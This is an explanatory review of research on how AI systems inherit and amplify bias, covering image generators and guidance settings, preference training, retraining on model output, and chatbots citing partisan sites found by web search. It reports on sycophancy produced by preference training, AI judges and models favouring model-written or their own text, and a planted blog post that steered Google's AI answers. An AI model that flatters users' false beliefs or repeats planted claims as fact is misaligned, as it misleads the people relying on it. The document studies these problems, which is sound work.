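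Recent studies have found that AI image generators also tend to make women look younger than men. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) found signs of ageing in 29.8% of the men that DALL·E 3 and Ideogram drew at work, compared with 15.6% of the women. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used four other generators to make images of women and men in 20 occupations. The women looked younger in 79 of the 80 combinations of generator and occupation, with average gaps of 1.8 to 9.1 years.

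In three of the four generators, the age gap was wider for better-paid jobs, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.65 in absolute value. The correlation for Google Images was much weaker, at 0.11, but the difference doesn't prove that the generators amplify the bias. Chakraborty and colleagues averaged many pictures for each of a few occupations, which removes much of the noise that weakens the Google figure. Women also looked younger in portraits whose prompts named no occupation, so the generators' association between women and youth isn't limited to work.

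## Image generators compared with their training images

Online pictures of workers already differ from census figures, so an image generator that copied them faithfully would produce skewed pictures. To find out whether a generator exaggerates the skew, researchers have to compare its output with its training images. The basic measure is the share of generated images that fit a stereotype minus the share of training images that do. If 75% of the training pictures of engineers show men and 90% of the generated ones do, the model has amplified the skew by 15 percentage points.

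### Cooks in the data and in the predictions

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) made an early comparison of this kind, using a model that labelled photographs rather than generating them. The model predicted what was happening in each photograph and who was doing it. Women made up 67% of the cooks in the training photographs. When the model labelled new photographs from the same collection, it identified the cook as a woman 84% of the time, an amplification of 17 percentage points. The average amplification across 212 activities was 5 points, and it was larger for activities that were already very lopsided in the data.

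The 2017 result is a poor guide to what image generators do, because a recognition model must give one answer per photograph. If the cook's face is hidden and two-thirds of cooks in the data are women, "woman" is the best guess every time, much as a language model at temperature zero always gives the majority's answer. A generator makes its pictures partly by chance, so it could in principle reproduce the 67/33 split.

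### What the word "female" does to a caption

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) made the closest study of a generator and its data in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*. They tested two early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open generator trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 images from each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They compared the share of women in these images with the share in 500 training images whose captions named the occupation. Software judged the gender of the faces in both sets.

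They measured each occupation's distance from an even split:

|*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

Here *G* is the percentage of women in the generated images and *T* the percentage in the training images. For engineers, *G* was 10% and *T* was 25%, so the amplification was 40 − 25 = 15 points. Using men's percentages gives the same result. The average for Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 12.57 points, excluding occupations in which the training data leaned towards one gender and the model towards the other.

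The researchers then noticed that the captions were very different from the prompts. About 60% of the captions stated the person's gender, and none of the prompts did. People also seem to mention gender more often when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender for 68% of the training pictures of female mechanics, compared with 30% for male mechanics.

Suppose a collection has 100 pictures of mechanics, 20 of women and 80 of men, and the captions state the gender of about 14 of the women (as in "female mechanic") and 24 of the men. The captions for the other 6 women and 56 men just say "mechanic". Women are then 20% of all the mechanics but only about 10% of those with the plain caption. A model that copied this perfectly would draw a woman about 10% of the time when someone typed "mechanic". A researcher who compared that with the 20% would find 10 points of amplification, even though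 the model had not exaggerated the bias in its training data.

The example simplifies, since a model can also learn something about mechanics from captions that say "female mechanic". But the figures for engineers fit it well. Women appeared in 40% of the training pictures of engineers whose captions stated a gender, in 10% of those whose captions didn't, and in 10% of the pictures the model generated.

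Captions and prompts also differed in other ways. Captions with the word "president" were often about the heads of companies or associations, while the short prompt tended to produce images of a US president. Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only the captions that most resembled the prompts, and then used the captions themselves as prompts.

| Training captions in the comparison | Text given to the model | Average amplification (points) |
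|---|---|---|
| Any that name the occupation | Short prompts | 12.57 |
| Those that don't state gender | Short prompts | 8.66 |
| Those most like the prompts | Short prompts | 6.76 |
| Those most like the prompts and without gender | Short prompts | 4.35 |
| Any that name the occupation | The same captions | 0.68 |
| Those that don't state gender | The same captions | 2.05 |

The 0.68 figure understates how much the model exaggerates gender bias, because most of those captions state the gender and the model drew the stated gender 98% of the time. The 2.05 figure is a fairer estimate and is still significantly above zero. The amounts behind the 4.35 figure also vary widely by prompt, from 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" to 8.72 for "A portrait photo of", and the study's results can't fully explain the difference. One possible cause is CLIP, an OpenAI model that Stable Diffusion uses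 to interpret prompts. OpenAI hasn't published CLIP's training data, so nobody outside the company can compare the model's associations with that data.

Most of the apparent amplification therefore came from comparing different kinds of text. Users can still notice the gap because they type short prompts. Someone who asks for an engineer gets a woman 10% of the time, although women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images.

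### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in an entire training collection, not only those in a sample of occupations. LAION-400M is older and smaller than the set used to train Stable Diffusion, and about 376 million of its images were still available when the team downloaded them. Software detected 276.8 million people in these images. Discarding figures too small to judge left about 200 million people in 107.5 million images. Classifiers labelled each person's apparent gender and race or ethnicity, and another model wrote a description of each person.

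Two people checked the labels on 648 images. The software never labeled a man as a woman or a woman as a man, but it sometimes assigned a gender based on clothing when the checkers thought there was too little evidence to tell. On race and ethnicity, its labels agreed with the checkers' about as well as the checkers agreed with each other, though neither level of agreement was especially high.

About 42% of the labelled figures were men and 35% were women, and the rest were unclear or mixed. In images whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime, men appeared 57% more often than their share of the collection would predict. People the software labelled as Middle Eastern appeared in these images about three times as often as expected, those it labelled as Black 51% more often, and those it labelled as White 22% less often.

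Girrbach and colleagues tested how much of this carries over to models, using more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, mostly from the list used in the Google Images research. For each word, they compared the share of women in training images whose captions included that word with the share in 100 pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from the prompt "A picture of a" plus the word. The correlation was 0.80, so a linear fit to the training shares explains about 64% of the variation between words in the generated pictures. For CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, the variation explained was between 57% and 71%, depending on which photographs the team used to test them.

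This is good evidence that models inherit bias, because simple counts predict which words a model will associate with women. But a correlation can't show whether the model copied the skew or enlarged it, as with the political corpora. The unexplained third isn't necessarily exaggeration by the model, either. The counts include captions that state a gender, a major problem in the earlier study, and a model can also learn indirectly from words that often appear together. The Stable Diffusion versions in the test had learned from parts of the larger LAION collection, which the team expected to be similar. The results for race and ethnicity were inconclusive because too few of the images showed people who weren't white.

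### Filters for attractive pictures

Developers rarely train on everything they collect. To train the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI used images filtered with the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a small model that scores how attractive people would find an image. About 1.2 billion images with English captions passed a threshold of 4.5, and about 625,000 passed a threshold of 6.5.

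In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) compared the captions in the two sets. Captions mentioning women were more common in the strict set than chance would predict, while captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less common. "Woman" or "women" appeared in 15,706 of the strict set's captions, "gay" in 102 and "lesbian" in 20. Captions about Christians, Hindus and Buddhists were more likely to be in the strict set than those about Jews and Muslims.

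The scores used to train the predictor came mainly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. When Taylor and colleagues ran it on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, nothing from the African, Egyptian or Islamic departments scored 6.5 or higher. Medium partly explains this, since the predictor also gave low scores to European sculpture. Comparing painters shows more clearly what kind of painting it scored highly. On another art site, 168 of 170 pictures by Antoine Blanchard, a painter of Paris street scenes, scored 6.5 or higher, compared with one of 762 by Picasso.

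These results describe captions, which often don't mention who is in the picture. A filter that favors fashion portraits could also raise the overall share of women in the images without changing their share among the engineers shown.

A different filter uses CLIP to choose images for training. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) found that this filter was more likely to exclude data about LGBTQ+ people and non-Western regions, and that it widened gaps already present in the unfiltered pool. As with Reddit votes, a skew that a filter adds before training counts as inherited, not amplified. Filtering could also account for some of the remaining difference in the Stable Diffusion results, because Seshadri and colleagues took their training images from the wider English collection, while the model later trained on filtered pictures.

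### Guidance and the 60/40 split

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing a little of it at each step. On its own, this process can preserve the proportions in its training images quite well. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used a set of celebrity faces to train generators that take no prompt. For clear-cut attributes, such as being male or wearing glasses, the share of generated pictures with the attribute differed from the share in the training data by an average of 0.71 points.

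The difference was 3.25 points for attributes that come in degrees, such as looking young or smiling. Part of that comes from the classifier, because many faces are near its cutoff and a slight change in the pictures can flip many labels. The team's smaller diffusion model matched the training proportions less closely than its larger one. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) suggests the opposite effect of size, at least when size means depth. A shallow model drew a blond man, while deeper models given the same starting noise drew a blond woman or a man with darker hair, both of which were more common in the data.

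Generators that follow prompts usually add a step called classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, developed. During training, they removed the label or caption from some of the images at random, so that one model learned to work both with and without it. When the model makes a picture, it estimates the noise twice at each step, and the software combines the estimates:

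(1 + *w*) ε(*z*, *c*) − *w* ε(*z*)

Here *z* is the unfinished picture, *c* is the prompt, ε(*z*, *c*) is the estimate with the prompt and ε(*z*) is the estimate without it. When the setting *w* is 0, the model follows the prompt without any extra push. Higher values move the picture further from what the model would have drawn without the prompt. Ho and Salimans found that this improved individual pictures but made them less varied as a group, and compared the effect to sampling at a low temperature.

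In an idealised case, guidance makes the probability of a picture *x* proportional to

*p*(*x* | *c*)^(1 + *w*) / *p*(*x*)^*w*

Suppose a model would draw men 60% of the time for some job and 50% of the time across all pictures of people. At *w* = 1, men get a weight of 0.6²/0.5 = 0.72 and women 0.4²/0.5 = 0.32. The men's share is therefore 0.72/1.04, or about 69%. It rises to 84% at *w* = 3.

A temperature of 0.5 would also turn 60% into 69%, but it matches guidance here only because the overall split is even. Lowering the temperature enlarges whatever is in the majority, while guidance enlarges whatever distinguishes pictures of the job from other pictures, so the effect of guidance depends on the overall share of men.

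| Men in all pictures of people | Men for the job without guidance | Men for the job at *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 77% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 60% | 49% |

In the first row, women are the majority overall, so the job looks more male by contrast. A filter that let in more portraits of women without changing the pictures of the job could therefore make the guided pictures of that job more male.

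Real generators don't follow this formula exactly. *What does guidance do?* (2024) examined simple cases in which guidance produces a different mix of pictures from the one the formula predicts, because the software combines the two estimates at every level of noise, not just in the finished picture. Many programs state the strength as 1 + *w*, and 7.5 is a common setting. Under the formula, that setting would raise 60% to 95%, a much larger increase than the few points of amplification that remained in Stable Diffusion once the captions matched.

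*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact analysis of guidance in a simplified model. Guidance exaggerates the features that distinguish each group of pictures. It also exerts a limited pull on the results towards the image the model would produce if the starting noise were zero everywhere. The paper reports both effects in large image generators. If that image for "lawyer" shows a man, the pull could reduce the number of women, but the theory is about image features in general and doesn't predict a gender ratio.

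### One trained model, several levels of bias

If settings like guidance matter, changing only the settings should make the same trained model's pictures more or less biased. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How I Met Your Bias*. They used handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, where, for example, most of the zeros were on red, and faces, where most young people were women and most old people were men. They also tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 with the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer".

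Stronger guidance produced more pictures that fitted the pattern in the data. The share of these pictures was lower than in the training set with weak guidance and few steps, and higher with strong guidance, so the same model could either reduce or amplify the skew. The digits are the most reliable evidence, because the researchers chose the proportions and could check the colours exactly. For the faces, the paper gives the skew in the data as 95% in one place and 99.5% in another, so it is hard to say where reduction ends and amplification begins.

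The number of steps also mattered. As it increased, the share of men among Stable Diffusion's lawyers rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so women went from about one picture in 20 to one in 77. The share of men kept rising after a score for image quality had levelled off. Roos and colleagues did not estimate the share of men among the lawyers in the training images, so their result shows that the settings change the bias, but not whether the model amplified the bias in those images at either setting.

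They suggest that taking only a few steps causes numerical errors early on, which push some pictures off the usual path and towards rarer results. If so, the less biased pictures are partly the product of these errors, and the pictures made with many steps are closer to what the model learned. Adding fresh random noise along the way increased the bias, but only while the relevant feature was taking shape. They think this happens because most paths lead to the common result, so a random jump is more likely to land on one of those paths.

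When an audit reports a single figure for a generator, that figure therefore depends partly on the settings chosen. The 2 to 4 points left over in Seshadri and colleagues' results are small enough that different settings might have removed or doubled them.

### Newer generators

Developers of the leading image generators no longer publish their training images, so recent studies compare the output with other benchmarks, such as the US workforce. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion. Men made up 77.0% of the people in images from version 1.5, 77.3% in 2.1, 81.0% in SDXL and 70.1% in version 3 Medium. Women's share was on average 20 to 31 percentage points below their share of the US workforce. In SDXL's images, 31% of hairstylists were women, compared with 92% of real hairstylists.

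Gupta and Brown call this gap "amplification", but the term can mislead because the gap includes skew already in the training images as well as any the model added. For example, if 10% of a model's pictures of engineers showed women, that share would be below the 16% in the workforce figures but the same as in the training pictures with plain captions.

Generators from different developers don't all have the same gender bias. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) compared six open models on hospital jobs and found that Qwen-Image and SDXL produced mostly men, while FLUX.1-dev produced women in most roles. Adding "corporate" to the prompt led to more men and adding "beautiful" led to more women, although Qwen-Image's output hardly changed.

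In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) asked two commercial systems for photorealistic pictures of "a person", "a human being", "an individual" and "someone". Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image drew women 93.7% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew men 70.6% of the time. OpenAI's results varied with the wording, with men in 99.2% of pictures for "a human being" but 27.5% for "someone". Software classified more than 95% of the people in each system's pictures as white.

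Both companies probably trained on many of the same web pictures, which could help explain why the results on race are so similar. Shared data can't explain the opposite results on gender, which could instead come from differences in filtering, captions, later training or settings. Outsiders can't separate the effects of these differences.

Current generators also make people look more attractive than they do in photographs. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 systems released between 2022 and 2026 with prompts that didn't mention appearance. For all 23 systems with enough rated images, human raters scored the generated faces as more attractive than photographs of real people, by 0.34 to 2.06 points on a seven-point scale. Three automated measures also gave generated white faces higher scores than generated Black faces.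 The gap was much smaller for photographs (0.23 standard deviations on one measure, compared with 0.61 for generated faces), so it probably isn't only due to the measures favouring white faces.

That comparison makes a bias in the generators more likely, but the photographs were not the training images. If developers had filtered the training data for attractive pictures, its faces may have been better looking than those in the photographs, and the generators may have copied those looks.

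Refusals also make it harder to compare current systems. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests, including 44% of the prompts about race, while OpenAI's GPT Image 2 failed to return one for only 0.3%. The Google model's average bias score therefore leaves out many of the prompts most likely to reveal a stereotype.

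## How preference ratings and model-written text enlarge a slant

An image generator's settings can exaggerate a pattern after training. Training itself can also exaggerate a language model's slant, when developers train it to produce answers that a model of human preferences rates highly or train it on text that earlier models wrote.

### From a mild taste to a habit

To collect preferences, companies show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. A preference model learns from these choices to give every answer a score. In the usual method, if *d* is the first answer's score minus the second's, the estimated probability that a person prefers the first is

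1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*))

Suppose raters compare equally well-written answers about the rail line and choose the one that supports it 60% of the time. The preference model can match that rate by scoring supporting answers about 0.41 higher.

Developers then train the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what it does in the ideal case. Training multiplies the original probability of each answer by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's score and *β* is the strength of the push, then rescales the results to add up to one. In the rail example, the share of supporting answers changes like this:

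| Strength (*β*) | Model that began at 50% | Model that began at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 86% |
| 3 | 77% | 93% |
| 5 | 88% | 97% |

At a strength of 1, the evenly split model ends up supporting the line 60% of the time, the same rate at which the raters favoured support. At 5, it supports the line 88% of the time. At that same strength, a model that had already learned from its corpus to support the line 80% of the time would almost stop writing the other side.

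Some systems write several answers and return the one with the highest score. A model might write four drafts, each equally likely to support or oppose a position. If supporting drafts always scored even slightly higher, the system would return an opposing one only when all four opposed the position, or one time in 16.

Real answers differ in many ways, and a good answer that opposes a slant can outscore a poor one that supports it. Shapira and colleagues show that a tendency grows only if it is more common among high-scoring answers than among answers overall. They studied sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. Answers that agreed often scored higher, and the gap in scores predicted whether a model would become more or less sycophantic.

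### Lists, jargon and vague answers

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for such tastes in real preference data. They tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions to strengthen that feature while changing little else. Three people judged each pair of answers. The researchers compared the majority verdict with the choices of four preference models trained on the same public dataset and three commercial models used as judges.

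In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from that collection, raters chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers had one. When only one answer used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. In the test, models chose the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%.

The preference models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of pairs on average, and in more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. The commercial AI judges chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%.

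The 65.5% and 89.5% figures for lists measure different things, so the rise does not by itself show amplification. A preference model that had learned the 65.5% exactly would choose the list in every pair where nothing else differed, because it would score the list slightly higher. People in the test also liked lists about as much as the preference models did. Jargon is more worrying, because raters had barely favoured it in the training data and the preference models chose it far more often than people did in the test. Across all five features, the correlation was −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong preference model, so people slightly avoided what the model rewarded.

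To repair the preference models, Bharadwaj and colleagues added counterexamples. They took pairs in which neither answer showed a feature, rewrote the rejected answer to include it, and kept it labelled as rejected. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The models hadn't been overrating those last two features, so penalising them pushed the models too far the other way. Scores on a general benchmark for preference models hardly changed. The researchers did not report training an assistant with the repaired models.

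### Sycophancy before the ratings

Researchers have often blamed preference ratings for sycophancy without testing earlier stages of training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested those earlier stages, using three sycophancy tests on three small open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3). Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Across all nine, the average change was only about 0.3 points.

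Tülu 3's tendency to agree with a user's stated opinions rose more after it learned from example dialogues than after preference training. On a test where 50% would be neutral, it scored 72.1% as a base model, 84.8% after the example dialogues and 92.0% after preference training. OLMo 3's largest increase on this test, 11.7 points, came after preference training, in a stage that rewards answers software can check.

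Human taste may still be partly responsible despite these results. In all three model families, the preferred answers in the training pairs activated an internal pattern linked to sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones did. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of the example dialogues. The tastes of one company's raters could therefore reach another company's model through these dialogues, before that model's own preference training begins.

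### Whose survey answers the models matched

The best-known evidence that later training changes a model's opinions comes from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys and compared the models' answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. A score of 1 means that the probability a model gives each option exactly matches the share of the group that chose it.

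The base models were closest to moderates and people on low incomes. OpenAI's later models, trained on human feedback, were relatively closer to liberals and to well-educated or well-paid people. The table compares one of OpenAI's base models with the newest of these later models.

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderates | 0.792 | 0.705 |
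| Liberals | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The trained model matched every group in the table less well than the base model did, but the drop was smaller for liberals than for conservatives. The matches worsened mainly because the trained model usually gave more than 99% of its probability to a single option. Suppose half of a group picks the first of four answers and half picks the second. To match them, a model that always picks the first would have to shift half its probability by one step out of a possible three, so it scores 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.83, even though its answer is as popular as any. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 came close to always giving the most common liberal or moderate answer and did not reflect the views of people who disagreed. For instance, its answers showed 99% approval of Joe Biden.

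Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups it resembled fit the raters OpenAI had described in an earlier paper, who were mostly young and college-educated. OpenAI hasn't published who rated answers for its commercial models, so this match is only suggestive. AI21's trained model showed no such shift and remained closest to moderates and people on low incomes, so training on feedback doesn't push every model the same way. All nine models, including the base models, matched people over 65 poorly, so the choice of raters can't be the only reason for that gap.

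Later studies of newer models mostly found a shift to the left. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that base models were close to neutral and that instruction tuning moved all three open model families it tested to the left, though none became extreme. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that post-training introduces or substantially amplifies the partisan pattern.

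*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) points out that the shift may be partly an artefact, because base models are hard to measure. Human ratings aren't the only possible cause of a real shift, since the post-training data that Ceron and colleagues examined leaned further left than the pretraining data.

The collapse onto one answer may be partly reversible. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) trained models on one side's answers to Pew questions, which made them worse at taking another perspective on request. Further training on recognition tasks made them better than the base model at taking other perspectives on request, but their default answers stayed about 90% one-sided.

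### A model retrained on its own news

Web pages increasingly contain model-written text, and developers also generate text to train models. If a model's output is more slanted than its training data, a second model trained on that output starts with more slanted data than the first did.

In the rail example, suppose 60% of human texts support the line and each model writes at a temperature of 0.5. The first model supports the line 69% of the time. A second model trained only on the first one's output reaches 84%, and a third reaches 96%. Adding fresh human text limits this growth. The share levels off at 90% if half of each new corpus is human-written, and at about 70% if fifteen-sixteenths of it is. At a temperature of 1, a model that perfectly copied the mix of views in its training text would not drift systematically.

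Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, ran this kind of loop with GPT-2. They first trained the model on 1,518 American political articles, split equally between left-leaning, centre and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote a replacement for every article by continuing its headline and each successive passage. Each later model was trained on the previous one's replacements, for ten generations. A classifier trained on other articles from the same period labelled the slant of the output.

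Before this training, the classifier labelled 46.8% of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning and 47.9% as centre. Training on the balanced human articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7%. The share peaked at 67.6% in generation 6 and then levelled off. In one example, the original article said "undocumented" immigrants, but every generation of the model wrote "illegal immigrants".

Wang and colleagues had the model generate text deterministically, much as it would at a temperature of zero, which made some growth in the slant likely. Their classifier was accurate on human journalism, but its accuracy is less certain on the repetitive and often incoherent text that later generations of the model produced.

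### Separating slant from general decline

Models retrained on their own output tend to lose rare words and ideas and eventually write nonsense, a process called model collapse. Wang and colleagues tested whether the growing slant was just a symptom of model collapse. They scored each sentence from 0 for noise to 3 for clear prose, and the average fell over the generations. Perplexity improved, but this was misleading because repetitive text is easy to predict.

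They then tried two ways to stop the decline. Replacing 10% of each synthetic dataset with real articles kept the text coherent, and only 41.9% of the final generation's articles leaned right. Keeping all the earlier datasets had almost the same effect (42.7%). The first version of the paper, by Wang and colleagues, therefore reported that both methods dealt with both the loss of coherence and the rightward slant.

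In a later experiment, the team started with articles from centre outlets only and again kept 10% real text. The writing stayed coherent, but the share of centre articles rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. In the version published in 2025, Wang and colleagues conclude that bias can grow even when collapse is under control. The slant did grow from one generation to the next, but even at 88.2% the model was less one-sided than its original data, which was all from centre outlets, so it hadn't amplified the slant in the strict sense.

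Wang and colleagues also examined the neurons in 66 trained versions of the model. Changes in the weights of 3,243 of its 9,216 neurons were associated with changes in slant, and changes in the weights of 1,033 were associated with changes in quality. Only 389 neurons were in both groups, which they take as a sign that slant and quality have separate mechanisms. Two unrelated groups of those sizes would share about 364 neurons by chance, so the result is consistent with separate mechanisms, but it doesn't show that any of the neurons produced the slant.

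Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, found a similar pattern for gender with a small Qwen model. They first trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. Then, five times, they had it rewrite the biographies from their opening words and retrained it on the results. After each round, the model had to choose between two professions for real biographies it hadn't seen. The typical gap between its accuracy for men and for women grew from 13.2 to 19.4 percentage points. When the choice was between "nurse" and "physician", it recognised male nurses 9 points less often than female nurses at the start and 43 points less often by the end.

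The first round gives the clearest evidence that bias can grow before ability falls. The gap widened to 15.8 points while the score on a general knowledge test barely changed, from 42.1% to 42.0%. By the fifth round, the knowledge score was down to 32.1%, so the bias was no longer separate from a loss of ability. When the model instead wrote new biographies after seeing three examples, the gap rose to 18.8 points and then fell back to 13.5. The knowledge score had fallen to the level of guessing, so the smaller gap wasn't a recovery. Bias grew less, and less steadily, when Proskurina and colleagues restarted each round from an earlier model.

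### What fresh human text prevents

In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) report the most extensive test of fresh data. They ran chains of 20 generations with small models, adding new human posts to a growing pool each generation. On a set of tweets, quality and variety hardly changed when only one-sixteenth of the added text came from models. Both fell further as the model-written share rose to about half, then levelled off. The declines also varied by source, and were far larger with one collection of Reddit posts than with another.

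One test used tweets by US senators in five mixes of left and right. When the human tweets were strongly partisan in either direction, the generated tweets became more moderate over time. A moderate left lean in the human tweets grew stronger in the generated ones, while a moderate right lean reversed.

A pull towards one point, somewhat left of centre, would explain all of these results. Each generation in Kovač and colleagues' chains started from a fresh base model, which could have reintroduced the same leaning each time. GPT-2's drift to the right could be a similar pull towards a different point. If so, retraining can enlarge the slant in the human text or replace it with the model's own, and the replacement may look like moderation.

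People can also carry a model's slant into new text. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe hiring experiments in which participants largely adopted the racial preferences of a moderately biased model and resisted only when the bias was extreme. Decisions like these can affect what people later write, so labelling and removing model-written pages wouldn't fully keep the slant out of later training data.

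### Tendencies without an obvious human source

Models' preference for model-written text appears to have no counterpart in what people wrote or chose. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), models chose between items, such as products and scientific papers, that had been described by either people or language models. They mostly favoured the items that models had described. Human assistants made the same choices without knowing who had written each description, and the study counted only a preference stronger than theirs as bias. Better writing alone therefore can't easily explain the result, unless the models noticed qualities that the assistants missed.

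*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed the data and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing over that of other models. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite other research in which models did rate their own work above that of other models, even when people judged the texts equally good. The tasks differed, so both findings could be right.

Models' preference for model-written text could still come indirectly from people. Raters may have slightly preferred a certain polished style, preference training may have taught assistants to write that way, and models trained on similar ratings may have learned to favor it. Training would then have enlarged a small human preference. Comparing the choices of base models with those of the assistants built from them would help test this.

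Biases towards invented groups are harder to trace to people. In research that Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite, models selecting candidates came to favour some invented groups over others, although the experimenters had controlled the candidates' quality. Such a bias could start by chance. Suppose a model hires from two equally able groups, its first hire from one does badly, and it then hires only from the other. It never collects the evidence that would correct its mistake, and removing stereotypes from its training data wouldn't prevent this.

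## One-sided pages read at the moment of answering

A chatbot that searches the web can repeat the slant of a page it never trained on, even one that appeared this morning.

### From a question to a list of sources

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot which candidates for the county council support the new rail line. The model turns the question into one or more search queries. A search engine ranks the matching pages, and the software puts a few of them, or passages from them, into the prompt. The model then writes a summary with citations.

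Information about who is behind a page can be lost at several of these steps. A site may name its owner only on its "About" page, which the software may not fetch. The model then has the site's name but not who pays for it. When the model combines several pages into one summary, it may present a campaign's claim and a newspaper's report in the same neutral tone. The citation identifies the page the model used, but not the site's owner or the page's sources.

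NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had received medical treatment in France had stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. The claim came from a video that impersonated the magazine and was spread by pro-Russian websites and Russian state media. Meta AI said it couldn't find official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

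Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, according to NPR. Google replied that an overview sometimes draws on several pages and can run extra searches in the background. A reader who checks every link may therefore never see the page behind a claim.

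### Subjects that few people write about

Suppose a campaign has published four pages about the rail line, and the chatbot's software reads five relevant pages chosen at random for each answer. If there are 200 relevant pages in total, about 10% of answers will draw on at least one of the campaign's. If there are only eight, every answer will, and on average half the pages the software reads will be the campaign's. Real search engines don't choose at random, but even a perfect ranking can't make up for a lack of independent reporting.

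Researchers call this kind of gap a data void. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a small study of chatbots that cited Kremlin-linked websites, found little evidence that Russia had manipulated the models by flooding the web with disinformation. The chatbots may have cited those sites because there were few credible pages on the same subjects. NPR reports that Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich similarly found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce.

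Sometimes a single page is enough to determine an AI model's answer. Gadget Review's *Google’s AI is Being Manipulated While Company Scrambles* describes a journalist who published a blog post in which he claimed to be a world-champion hot-dog eater. Google's AI search features repeated the claim as fact within 24 hours. Presumably no other page discussed his record in competitive eating.

### Partisan sites that look like local newspapers

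Local politics is full of data voids, and political groups have filled some of them with websites that look like independent local newspapers. Critics call these sites "pink slime". Groups on the left and right both use them. According to The New York Sun's *Democrats Fire Up ‘Fake News’ Websites to Sway Battleground State Voters*, the company Metric Media set up as many as 1,200 sites that championed conservative candidates before the 2020 election. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that in Alaska's 2026 Senate race, American Independent Media was behind the left-leaning *Alaska Independent*, and the Republican-aligned group One Nation was behind *The Alaska Navigator*.

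In September 2026, analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, published an audit of seven chatbots in Politico's magazine. They picked six left-leaning and six right-leaning pink slime sites and based their questions on the midterm candidates and issues those sites had recently covered. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the main results. Of 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one pink slime site, and only one noted that such a site was partisan. The percentages for the individual chatbots fit 24 questions each, which gives these counts:

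| Chatbot | Answers citing a pink slime site (of 24) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 13 | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 13 | 54.2% |
| Claude | 12 | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 10 | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 9 | 37.5% |
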